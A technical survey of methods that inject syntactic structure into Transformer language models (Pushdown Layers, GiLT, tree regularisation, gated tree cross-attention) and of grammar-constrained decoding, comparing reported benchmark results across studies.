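In Transformer attention, the current position has a query vector, and every position it can use has a key vector. The better a key matches the query, the more the key's position contributes. *Pushdown Layers* (Murty, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) adds information about the partial tree to the keys.

Their model keeps a tape with one number for each word, its depth. A word that has not yet joined a phrase has depth 0, and its depth rises by one each time it becomes part of a new, larger phrase. For "The dog is happy", the tape changes like this:

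| New word | What it joins | Tape afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| dog | "The" | The 1, dog 1 |
| is | Nothing yet | The 1, dog 1, is 0 |
| happy | "is", and then "The dog" | The 2, dog 2, is 2, happy 2 |

In the last step, "is happy" becomes a phrase, which gives both words depth 1. This phrase then joins "The dog", which adds one to the depth of all four words.

Let hₖ be the vector at the current position and hⱼ the vector of an earlier word. K and Q are the matrices that turn vectors into keys and queries, and dₖⱼ is a learned vector for the earlier word's current depth. The attention score is

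score(k, j) = K(hⱼ + dₖⱼ) · Qhₖ = Khⱼ · Qhₖ + Kdₖⱼ · Qhₖ

The first term is the ordinary score and the second is the effect of depth. In the cabinet sentence, the tape just before the verb contains 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, so "cabinet" is deeper than "keys". If the network has learned to subtract 2 from the score of words at depth 3, the weight of "cabinet" relative to "keys" falls by a factor of e², or about 7. But "The" and "to" have the same depth as "keys", so the tape alone does not identify the subject.

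This is a softer constraint than the mask in *Transformer Grammars* because every word stays visible. The model predicts each word and then what that word joins. During training, a parser's trees determine the tape in advance, so the network can process all positions in parallel. One drawback is that the network does not recompute a word's vector when the tape changes. In "The dog in the park", the vector for "in" still reflects the tape as it was before the model read "the park".

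Murty and colleagues trained a 16-layer model with Pushdown Layers on newspaper text. Its SG score was 82.3, compared with 69.5 for a plain Transformer, and its BLiMP score was 75.6, compared with 70.1. Perplexity hardly changed. On the agreement suites, the plain model got less than 60% of items right and the Pushdown model nearly 80%. The Pushdown model also gave less attention to the distracting noun, which fits the intended mechanism but does not prove that the mechanism caused the improvement. In a separate experiment on Wikipedia text, a plain model needed over 40 million tokens to beat the SG score that a Pushdown model reached with 10 million.

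Some of the gain may come from learning to predict the tree rather than from the tape. An experiment on nested brackets controlled for this by training the plain model to predict attachments too. On strings nested more deeply than those in training, the model with the tape chose the right closing bracket 68.3% of the time and the plain model 40.6%, so the tape itself helped. The English experiments did not include this control.

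Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GiLT*, and Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, both later rebuilt Pushdown Layers and found smaller gains.

| Study | SG, plain | SG, Pushdown | Perplexity, plain | Perplexity, Pushdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murty and colleagues | 69.5 | 82.3 | 20.1 | 19.9 |
| Huang and colleagues | 72.1 | 74.6 | 14.8 | 14.6 |
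| Wang and colleagues | 69.8 | 74.9 | 15.4 | 19.3 |

The studies differ in training text, tokenisation and scoring, so the table doesn't show which estimate is right. Wang and colleagues also tested a plain model with two meaningless pause symbols after every word. It scored 77.0 on the suites, higher than their Pushdown model, but about four points lower than that model on BLiMP. As in translation, extra steps without syntax can account for part of an apparent gain.

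### Dependency graphs instead of trees

GiLT (Graph-Infused Layers Transformer) uses the same method with a dependency graph. Huang and colleagues tried syntactic dependency trees and three kinds of semantic dependency graph, which record the roles that words play in an event. A semantic graph can link "Jane" in "Jane wanted to sleep" to both verbs and leave out words like "the", whereas in a tree each word depends on exactly one other word.

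As each word arrives, the model predicts how many links it has to earlier words and adds that many of the most probable ones. It then computes three numbers for every word so far. Suppose that for "Jane had a cat" the graph links the root to "had" and links "had" to both "Jane" and "cat":

- **Degree** counts a word's links, with a weight of 10 for outgoing links and 1 for incoming ones. "Had" has two outgoing links and one incoming link, so its degree is 21. The degree of "cat" is 1.
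- **Distance** is the length of the shortest path from the current word. A step along a link counts as 10 and a step against it as 1. From "cat" to "Jane", the distance is 1 + 10 = 11.
- **Depth** is the number of links between the word and the root, plus one. It is 2 for "had", 3 for "Jane" and 0 for "a", which has no links.

The network turns these numbers into a vector and adds it to the word's key, in place of the depth vector in Pushdown Layers.

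Huang and colleagues trained their models on the same newspaper text. They tested them on every tenth BLiMP pair, except for *Dependency Transformer Grammars*, for which they quoted the published score on the full set.

| Model | Perplexity | BLiMP | SG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Transformer, 252 million parameters | 14.8 | 75.1 | 72.1 |
| Larger plain Transformer, 334 million | 14.7 | 75.4 | 71.8 |
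| Pushdown Layers | 14.6 | 74.0 | 74.6 |
| GiLT, syntactic dependency trees | 15.5 | 76.1 | 72.3 |
| GiLT, semantic graphs (PAS) | 15.0 | 73.0 | 75.7 |
| GiLT, semantic graphs (DM) | 14.9 | 74.9 | 76.3 |
| GiLT, semantic graphs (PSD) | 14.9 | 75.7 | 79.7 |
| *Dependency Transformer Grammars* | 14.9 | 76.1 | 81.2 |

The best version of GiLT raises the SG score by 7.6 points at almost the same perplexity. Size does not explain the gain, because the larger plain model has slightly more parameters than GiLT's roughly 322 million and does no better than the smaller plain model. On BLiMP, the best version gains only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance with about 6,700 pairs.

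Removing any one of the three features lowers the SG score to between 73.8 and 75.3, so most of the gain seems to depend on having all three. The drops could also reflect large variation between training runs, which the study does not report. The study also has no test with random graphs, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from the correct links.

Syntactic trees barely helped GiLT on the suites. Huang and colleagues suggest two reasons. The one that fits the results better is that GiLT makes poor use of the properties of trees, because another design does well with the same kind of tree. The other is that graphs with fewer links contain fewer parser errors and are easier to model. The best graphs do have fewer links per sentence than the syntactic trees, with an average of 16.9 compared with 24.2, but the PAS graphs have 24.6 and still scored 3.4 points higher than the trees.

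That design, from *Dependency Transformer Grammars*, writes a symbol for each link between two words, updates the vector of the main word and hides the other. When it reaches the verb in the cabinet sentence, "keys" is the only word of the subject still visible. In the original tests, a plain model scored 76.6 on the SG suites, a model that wrote the links but used ordinary attention scored 81.1, and the full design scored 83.9. The version with links and ordinary attention did best on BLiMP. Writing the links therefore accounted for more than half of the SG gain, much as writing brackets did for Zhao and colleagues.

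GiLT's main practical advantage over that design is speed. With a single candidate, it generates 43 tokens per second, compared with 24 for Dependency Transformer Grammars and 53 for the plain model. With the 300 candidates used for the grammar tests, GiLT slows to 3.5 tokens per second, while the other design runs out of memory on the same graphics card.

### Using a parser only during training

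A third approach changes the training objective and leaves the vocabulary and network as they are. An early version, *Structural Guidance for Transformer Language Models* by Qian, Naseem and colleagues, trained the model to predict parsing steps as a separate task. In *Tree-Planted Transformers*, Yoshida, Someya and Oseki trained attention weights to reflect syntactic trees. In *Sneaking Syntax into Transformer Language Models with Tree Regularization*, Nandi, Manning and Murty (2025) added a term to the training loss that encourages the network to keep the contents of a phrase separate from the surrounding words.

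Let hⱼ be the network's vector after word j, scaled to length 1. The part of a vector x that has nothing in common with y is

orth(x, y) = x − (x · y)y

Its length is 1 if the two vectors are at right angles and 0 if they are the same. For the words from i to j, the method measures how different the vector at the end is from the one just before the start, and how different the next vector is from the one at the end:

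separation(i, j) = |orth(hⱼ, hᵢ₋₁)| + |orth(hⱼ₊₁, hⱼ)|

The loss compares the possible ways of splitting each phrase in two. "Is very happy" can split into "is" and "very happy", which is correct, or into "is very" and "happy". The score s of a split is the sum of the separations of its two parts, and the loss is

log(exp s(correct) + exp s(incorrect)) − s(correct)

If the correct split scores 3.0 and the incorrect one 2.0, the loss is 0.31. If training moves the scores to 3.5 and 1.5, the loss falls to 0.13. Nandi and colleagues applied this loss to two of the eight attention heads in one layer, once every ten training steps. Training took about 25% longer, but the finished model runs exactly like a plain one and needs no parser.

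| Model trained on newspaper text | BLiMP | SG |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 72.2 | 71.9 |
| With random trees | 73.4 | 71.8 |
| With a parser's trees | 74.8 | 80.0 |

Random trees did not improve syntactic generalisation (SG) scores, which is good evidence that the correct structure matters for the SG suites. On BLiMP, random trees gave nearly half the gain that correct trees did. Perplexity rose slightly on text like the training data, from 21.6 to 22.3, and fell from 49.1 to 44.6 on the Penn Treebank. The method still improved SG scores somewhat when only 1% of the sentences had parses.

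The SG score of 80.0 is slightly below the 82.3 that Murty and colleagues reported for Pushdown Layers. The network may therefore get much of the benefit of explicit syntax from what it learns during training, without using a tree when it generates text.

Nandi and colleagues also tested their models on McCoy and colleagues' question task. After long training, plain models chose the correct first word 42.1% of the time on average, compared with 99.6% for models with the extra loss. On the tense task, the extra loss raised the average from 47.2% to 90.4%. Unlike McCoy and colleagues' tree decoder, the models with the extra loss needed trees only in training. However, the plain models did much worse on questions than those in the earlier long-training experiments, which averaged at least 80%, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

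### Gated tree cross-attention

All the models so far started from scratch. Gao, Wang and Ding (2026), in *Gated Tree Cross-attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs*, added constituency trees to two much larger pretrained models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. The method has four steps:

1. A parser analyses the input beforehand.
2. The system averages the word vectors in each phrase to get one vector per phrase.
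3. Each layer of the model can attend to some of these phrase vectors, with small phrases in the lower layers and larger ones higher up.
4. A gate with a value between 0 and 1 controls how much of the result each attention head passes on. The system multiplies this by 0.15 and adds it to the word's own vector.

Gao and colleagues trained the models on multiple-choice questions, including fill-the-gap exam questions written by teachers. They first trained adapters, which are small additions to a model's existing weights, then only the new tree components, and finally both together. For comparison, they trained adapters alone for the same total number of steps.

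Training everything together from the start removed the benefit. BLiMP scores were 80.3 for Qwen and 80.4 for Llama, slightly below the models with adapters alone. The tree components add 1.55 billion trainable parameters to Qwen and 2.43 billion to Llama, compared with 0.01 billion for the adapters. These extra parameters evidently don't raise the score by themselves, though they could still contribute to the staged version's better score.

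### How much remains after pretraining

The results below compare each pretrained model with two versions trained further, one with trees and one without. CoLA tests how well a model judges whether a single sentence is acceptable, and its score is a correlation multiplied by 100. Sheared Llama is a Llama model cut down to 1.3 billion parameters.

| Model and method | Test | Original | More training, no trees | More training, trees |
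|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-medium, GiLT | SG | 79.4 | 84.6 | 85.5 |
| GPT-2-medium, GiLT | BLiMP | 82.8 | 83.1 | 83.2 |
| Sheared Llama, tree regularisation | SG | 80.7 | 83.9 | 85.5 |
| Sheared Llama, tree regularisation | BLiMP | 73.6 | 80.7 | 81.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, gated tree cross-attention | BLiMP | 78.58 | 80.87 | 83.12 |
| Llama-3-8B, gated tree cross-attention | BLiMP | 79.95 | 80.70 | 84.61 |
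| Qwen-2.5-7B, gated tree cross-attention | CoLA | 59.71 | 53.31 | 56.59 |
| Llama-3-8B, gated tree cross-attention | CoLA | 53.57 | 53.68 | 56.69 |

GPT-2 gains 6.1 points on the suites, but 5.2 of those come from more training on newspaper text and only 0.9 from GiLT. GiLT added 7.6 points to a model trained from scratch. Tree regularisation's SG gain similarly falls from 8.1 points to 1.6. Comparing only with the original model would make both methods look several times more effective than they are. Neither study reports how much these scores vary between runs, so GiLT's 0.9 points could be due to chance.

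The reason ordinary training on news helps so much is less obvious. Sheared Llama's perplexity on that text fell from 23.8 to 9.2, so it clearly adapted to the style, but the test sentences are not news. Perhaps models learn more about which sentences are grammatical from edited prose than from the mixed web text that made up most of their earlier training.

Models trained from scratch on much more text show a similar decline. Wang and colleagues compared plain models with ones that write brackets but use ordinary attention:

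| Parameters | SG, plain | SG, brackets | BLiMP, plain | BLiMP, brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 69.8 | 81.4 | 70.8 | 81.0 |
| 500 million | 80.9 | 83.4 | 72.3 | 82.8 |
| 1 billion | 88.0 | 90.0 | 79.7 | 81.8 |

The plain model with a billion parameters, trained on about 100 billion tokens of text, scores 88.0 on the suites, higher than any syntactic model in the earlier tables. Adding brackets improves its score by only about two points on either test. The two smaller models were trained on BBC news and the largest on educational web pages, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of scale. With 500 million parameters and only 0.8 billion tokens of training text, brackets still raised the BLiMP score by over ten points, so the amount of text may matter more than the size of the model. That would fit the finding that Pushdown Layers reduced the amount of text a model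 needed.

On agreement, the largest model with brackets scored 86.0% and the plain one 87.7%. These percentages fit a group of 57 items, in which case the scores differ by a single item. Brackets no longer give a visible advantage on the construction that first motivated this research. On ordinary tasks such as answering questions, the best bracket-writing model averaged 55.9%, the plain model 53.2% and a model with pause symbols 55.8%, so extra steps without syntax helped about as much as brackets.

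Gated tree cross-attention is the exception, scoring 2.3 points higher than adapters on BLiMP with Qwen and 3.9 points higher with Llama. On CoLA, the further training lowered Qwen's score, and the trees recovered only about half of the loss. The BLiMP gains may be slightly inflated because Gao and colleagues used BLiMP scores, among others, to choose the 0.15 weight. There seem to be no published tests of these methods on models with more than 8 billion parameters or on the leading models of 2026.

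### A parse of words that have not arrived

The gains from gated tree cross-attention are also hard to interpret because the parser reads the whole sentence before the model scores its first word. Pushdown Layers and GiLT instead predict the structure as they process the sentence. Gao and colleagues tried to prevent the model from looking ahead by hiding each phrase until the model reaches the phrase's last word. This keeps later words out of the phrase vectors, but the parser can still use those words to decide where earlier phrases begin and end.

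The word "man" is a noun in "The old man slept" and a verb in "The old man the walls". If the parser gets both right, "The old man" is a phrase in the first sentence, but in the second the phrase is just "The old". When the model reaches "man", it has seen the same three words in both sentences, but the available phrases differ and show whether a verb or an object comes next.

The way the system assigns phrases to layers can also reveal what comes later in the sentence. It calculates a phrase's height by subtracting the phrase's depth from that of the deepest word in the whole sentence. If a phrase near the start has depth 2 and the deepest word has depth 5, the phrase goes to layer 3. If the sentence instead continues with a word at depth 9, the same phrase goes to layer 7.

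The model therefore multiplies together probabilities that also depend on later words, whereas the chain rule requires each to depend only on the earlier ones. This does not necessarily favour the grammatical sentence in a BLiMP pair, since the parser processes both. But some of the gain could come from the parser's access to the finished sentence instead of a better decoder.

Tests with damaged trees don't show whether good trees help through their structure or through what they reveal about later words. On Qwen, random trees lowered the BLiMP score to 74.4 and another kind of scrambling lowered it to 60.6, both well below the original model's 78.6. The model clearly relies on the trees, but either explanation could account for these drops. If the model had been trained with useless trees, the gate should have closed and left the score near the 80.9 reached with adapters alone. Gao and colleagues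 do not make clear whether they retrained the model on the damaged trees. A more direct test would parse only the words up to each point and measure how much of the gain remains.

A decoder writing new text would have to parse unfinished sentences, and Ezquerro and colleagues found parsers much less accurate on these. When Gao and colleagues used a smaller version of their parser, which still read whole sentences, the BLiMP score fell to 78.3, slightly below the original model's. A parser restricted to the words so far could well remove the gain too.

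## Decoding under a formal grammar

Pushdown Layers and similar methods make some words more likely than others, but they do not rule any out. A decoder can be stricter with database queries, program code, logical forms and bracketed trees, because a formal grammar defines exactly which outputs are well formed. In grammar-constrained decoding, an incremental parser tracks the output as the model generates it and rules out every next token that cannot lead to a well-formed result. A finished output is therefore always well formed, but it can still be the wrong query or tree.

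### Masking tokens in a short query

At each step, the system computes a mask, which marks every token in the vocabulary as allowed or forbidden. *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) gives the usual rule. A token is allowed if at least one continuation would turn the text so far plus that token into a complete output under the grammar. The token that ends the output is allowed only if the text is already complete. The system sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero and divides the others by their sum:

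q(token | text so far) = p(token | text so far) / (sum of p over all allowed tokens)

Suppose a database has one table, `professionals`, with the columns `email_address` and `cell_number`. The grammar allows only queries of the form "select *column* from *table*", and a user asks for everyone's cell phone. With invented probabilities, decoding might go like this:

| Text so far | Model's probabilities | After masking |
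|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `select` 0.90, `The` 0.10 | `select` 1 |
| `select` | `cell` 0.70, `email` 0.20, `phone` 0.10 | `cell` 0.78, `email` 0.22 |
| `select cell_` | `phone` 0.68, `number` 0.30, `num` 0.02 | `number` 0.94, `num` 0.06 |
| `select cell_number` | `from` 0.95, end of output 0.05 | `from` 1 |
| `select cell_number from` | `professionals` 0.80, `staff` 0.20 | `professionals` 1 |

*PICARD* (Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau, 2021) describes a real case of the error in the third row, in which a T5 model wrote `cell_phone` for a column called `cell_number`. The paper's method prevents this error.

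The third row also shows why masking is harder than it looks. The grammar treats `cell_number` as one symbol, but the model writes it as several tokens. An ordinary parser processes only complete symbols, so after `cell_` it cannot reject `phone`, even though no column name starts with `cell_phone`. The system also needs a lexer, which groups characters into symbols, to track which column names are still possible. Conversely, one token such as `);` can contain two symbols. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes this mismatch between tokens and symbols as the main source of complexity in such systems.

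The mismatch can also lower accuracy, and *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that the drop can be considerable. The column name `number`, for example, can be written as one token or as `num` followed by `ber`. A system that allows only one way of splitting a word may force the model into token sequences that it rarely saw in training. Speed is less of a problem than it used to be. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports generating Java, Go, Python and JSON at close to the speed of unconstrained decoding.

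### How masking distorts the model's distribution

Suppose a model gives token A a probability of 0.9 and token B a probability of 0.1. Both can begin a valid output, so masking leaves their probabilities at 90% and 10%. But if the model continued freely, its output would be valid only 1% of the time after A and every time after B. Its own distribution over valid outputs is therefore very different:

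- A: 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, or 8% of the total of 0.109
- B: 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, or 92% of the total

Once the decoder has chosen A, masking forces it into one of the few valid continuations, however improbable the model finds them.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, call the chance of a valid completion the expected future grammaticality, c. To sample correctly, a decoder would choose each token with a probability proportional to

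p(token | text so far) × c(text so far + token)

Masking in effect treats every nonzero c as 1. Computing c exactly is intractable because it requires summing the probabilities of all valid continuations.

Park and colleagues asked the language model Mixtral for a string of 0s and 1s ending in 1. Without constraints, its output was correct about 90% of the time. Accuracy fell to 30% when they imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and five-digit strings beginning with 1. The model generated 0 as the first digit about half the time, which left 00000 as the only string the grammar allowed.

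Beam search can make the problem worse. Geng, Josifoski and colleagues (2023), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning*, asked LLaMA to list the facts stated in a text. Because some texts state no relevant facts, an empty list was valid, and it took only one token. A correct list took many tokens in an unfamiliar notation, and each token lowered the list's total probability. The empty list consistently ranked first until the researchers adjusted the scores for length.

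### Correcting the distortion

The simplest correction is to let the model write freely and discard invalid outputs. This gives exactly the right distribution, but in the example with A and B it takes about nine attempts per valid output, and with a strict grammar it can take far more.

Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, uses earlier attempts to refine its estimates of c. It starts with c = 1 for every valid beginning, which is equivalent to ordinary masking. Suppose its first attempt starts with A, and the model then puts 99% of its probability on forbidden tokens. ASAp lowers its estimate of c for A to 0.01, so at the next attempt A has a weight of 0.009 and B has a weight of 0.1. With enough attempts, the estimates converge to the true values.

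In tests with Mistral-7B, ASAp often converged slowly, even after 2,000 samples per problem, and its effect on correctness was mixed. On one programming problem, ASAp produced 1,588 correct programs and masking produced 12. On another, ASAp produced 69 and masking produced 363, partly because ASAp had not yet converged. But even an exact correction only restores the model's own relative probabilities for grammatical programs, which helps only if the model gives correct programs high probability.

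Sequential Monte Carlo sampling corrects several outputs at the same time. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, use these steps:

1. Extend each partial output by one token, using masking.
2. Multiply its weight by the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens.
3. When the weights become too uneven, draw a new set of partial outputs in proportion to their weights, so that promising ones are copied and poor ones disappear.

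If 100 partial outputs are split 90 to 10 between A and B, and the allowed next tokens have a total probability of 0.01 after A and 1 after B, the combined weights are 0.9 for A and 10 for B. These again normalise to 8% and 92%.

The weights can also include checks that are too slow to run on every possible token, such as executing a partly written program. Loula and colleagues tested the method on Python code, database queries, planning goals and molecules. Small open models using it outperformed models over eight times larger. The corrected weights and the slow checks both contributed to the improvement, so only part of it comes from removing the distortion.

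Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, avoided repeated sampling. For each grammar, they generated 1,000 unconstrained outputs with the model and trained a small classifier to predict whether the finished output would be valid, given the state of the parser and lexer and the next token. They used this prediction as an estimate of c. By a standard measure of divergence, the resulting distribution was four to five times closer to the correct one than masking's was. Decoding took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long. They did not evaluate whether the outputs solved the task.

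### Valid queries and valid trees

PICARD was an early test of masking on a practical task. Scholak and colleagues fine-tuned T5 on 7,000 questions paired with queries in SQL, the standard database language, and tested it on databases it had not seen. At each step, PICARD checked only the model's few most probable tokens. The table shows how often the query returned the right result:

| Model | Without PICARD (%) | With PICARD (%) |
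|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | 57.9 | 68.4 |
| T5-Large | 67.2 | 72.9 |
| T5-3B | 71.4 | 76.3 |
| T5-3B, with database contents in the input | 74.4 | 79.3 |

The smallest model gained the most. For T5-3B, the share of unusable queries fell from 12% to 2%, while accuracy rose by only about five points. Even in the best case, nearly a fifth of the queries ran without error and returned the wrong result.

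Some of the gain also came from checks that go beyond grammar. Asked for car makers and models, T5 wrote `select maker, model from car_makers`. This is well-formed SQL, but the only table with both columns is `model_list`. PICARD rejected the query only in its strictest mode, which checks that the chosen tables contain the columns. That mode was clearly more accurate than checking grammar alone.

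Geng and colleagues tested constituency parsing, where validity and correctness are easier to tell apart. They prompted LLaMA-33B with eight examples, without fine-tuning, and asked it to write bracketed trees for the shorter sentences of the Penn Treebank test set.

| What the grammar requires | Valid trees (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unconstrained) | 64.2 | 42.9 |
| Matching brackets and proper labels | 72.3 | 47.1 |
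| The same, with exactly the words of the sentence | 100.0 | 54.6 |

Making every tree valid raised F1 by almost 12 points, but the score was still below that of dedicated parsers, which exceed 95. A valid tree, with matching brackets and all the right words, can still be an incorrect parse, for example if it labels "cabinet are" as a noun phrase.

On COGS, the Berkeley parser may have beaten BART and T5 partly because it always produces a valid tree. Geng and colleagues' experiment suggests that validity accounts for only a modest part of such an advantage, although LLaMA had far fewer examples to learn from than BART and T5 did.

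Constraints help more when they contain information about the answer, as when Yao and Koller restricted BART to phrases in the correct tree. In another of Geng and colleagues' tasks, LLaMA-33B had to identify the person, place or thing a name referred to. It was right 54.1% of the time without constraints, 68.2% when the grammar allowed any entry in a large catalogue, and 80.3% when it allowed only a short list of candidates for that name.

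### Do constraints harm reasoning?

In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported that language models reasoned less accurately when they had to answer in a fixed format such as JSON. Much of the later research attributed the drop to masking. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of masking from the effect of asking for the format. They tested six open models with up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, science and logic puzzles, using four formats.

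| Condition | Valid format (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | – | 61.5 |
| Format requested in the prompt | 55.7 | 57.3 |
| Format requested and enforced by masking | 92.2 | 55.7 |

Asking for the format lowered accuracy by about four points, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. Many more outputs had a valid format, but the number of correct outputs did not rise. Most of the loss disappeared when the model first answered freely and then reformatted its answer. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes a way to do this in one pass by applying the constraints only after the model finishes reasoning.

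Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, defend masking with a short proof. Let Zₜ be the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t on the way to the correct answer. Then

q(correct answer) = p(correct answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Masking divides the answer's probability by Z at each step, where Z is the fraction of the probability that remains after masking. Z is never greater than 1, so masking cannot make the correct answer less probable. For example, if the correct answer has a probability of 0.5 and masking removes 20% of the probability at one step, the answer's probability rises to 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. The proof assumes that the constraints allow the correct answer and that the reasoning before it stays the same.

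This is consistent with the research on distortion, because the proof compares masking with free decoding, not with the corrected distribution. In the earlier example, suppose the only valid output after B is the correct answer. Free decoding and masking both give it a probability of 0.1, so masking does no harm, but the corrected distribution would give it 0.92.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the claim by asking models to join the last letters of four names. A separate model, Qwen3-32B, extracted the answer from each model's reasoning, once with masking and once without. Masking raised accuracy from 60.7% to 66.1% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 86.8% to 89.9% for the newer Qwen3.5-9B. But the constraint required exactly four letters, which again reveals something about the answer. Enforcing the format alone gave less consistent gains.

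The studies also score outputs differently. Lee and colleagues looked for the answer even when the format was invalid, while Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if a program could not extract it. The stricter rule naturally favours masking. It is reasonable if another program has to read the output, but it measures reasoning less well.

Some commercial models no longer lose accuracy when JSON is enforced. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast did at least as well with enforced JSON as with free text. GPT-5.4 nano also did well with JSON, but when Lee and colleagues enforced XML, its accuracy on mathematics fell by 59 points. Its output was valid XML, but the model filled the answer field with text like "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of an answer.

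### Incomplete grammars for code

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) found in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* that constraints usually reduced the number of working programs, even though the case for them is stronger in code, where a program with a syntax error cannot run. They tested six models on short problems in TypeScript, a language that checks whether values have the right type. With constraints on both syntax and types, the share of Qwen-2.5-32B's programs that passed all tests fell from 82.3% to 72.3%.

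The researchers attribute this to a checker that covers only part of the language. For example, it rejects a call to a function that the program defines later, although TypeScript allows this. The model then has to continue with tokens it gave low probability, and sometimes it keeps generating until it reaches the time or token limit. Such cases account for at most 3.5 of Qwen's ten lost points, so most of the loss must have another cause, such as finished programs that do the wrong thing.

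In a separate experiment with syntax rules alone, a complete grammar improved correctness by 2.5% for a model with 32 billion parameters and by up to 54% for one with 2 billion. Incomplete versions of the grammar reduced correctness by up to 97%. This is consistent with Nguyen and colleagues' proof, which does not apply if the grammar excludes the correct answer.

Larger models also have less to gain because they make fewer syntax errors. *Projectional Decoding* (2026) reports that syntactic constraints improved accuracy only for the smallest model tested, with 4 billion parameters. Richer constraints can still help considerably. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested them on code that calls online services. They more than doubled the average share of correct results, to 57%, on synthetic tasks where models only had to fill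 in the details of a call.

### Why ordinary prose is different

A grammar with separate symbols for singular and plural subjects could in principle correct the cabinet sentence, because the parser could rule out "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". But the grammar would also have to accept every good sentence the model might write, and no grammar of English is that complete. Even the detailed grammar that Wei, Pham and colleagues used could not parse some of their translation system's sentences, which could be due to errors in the sentences or gaps in the grammar. A decoder restricted to such a grammar would run into the gaps, much as the models did in TypeScript, and have to choose less natural wording. A more permissive grammar would have fewer gaps but accept more errors.

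Many errors are also grammatical. A French grammar would accept Google's translation "Mary manque cruellement à Jim", even though it reverses who misses whom. The same problem exists in formal languages. In the COGS example, T5 made the tray the object of "screamed". A grammar that records which verbs take objects would reject this but still accept a logical form in which the tray screams. To find such errors, the system would have to compare the output with the meaning of the original sentence.

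Sequential Monte Carlo can use graded scores instead of a strict yes or no, so it does not need a complete grammar. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) uses it to steer the syntax of generated text. This approach could make a desired structure more likely without ruling out others. However, someone still has to specify that structure, and in translation it depends on the meaning of the source sentence.
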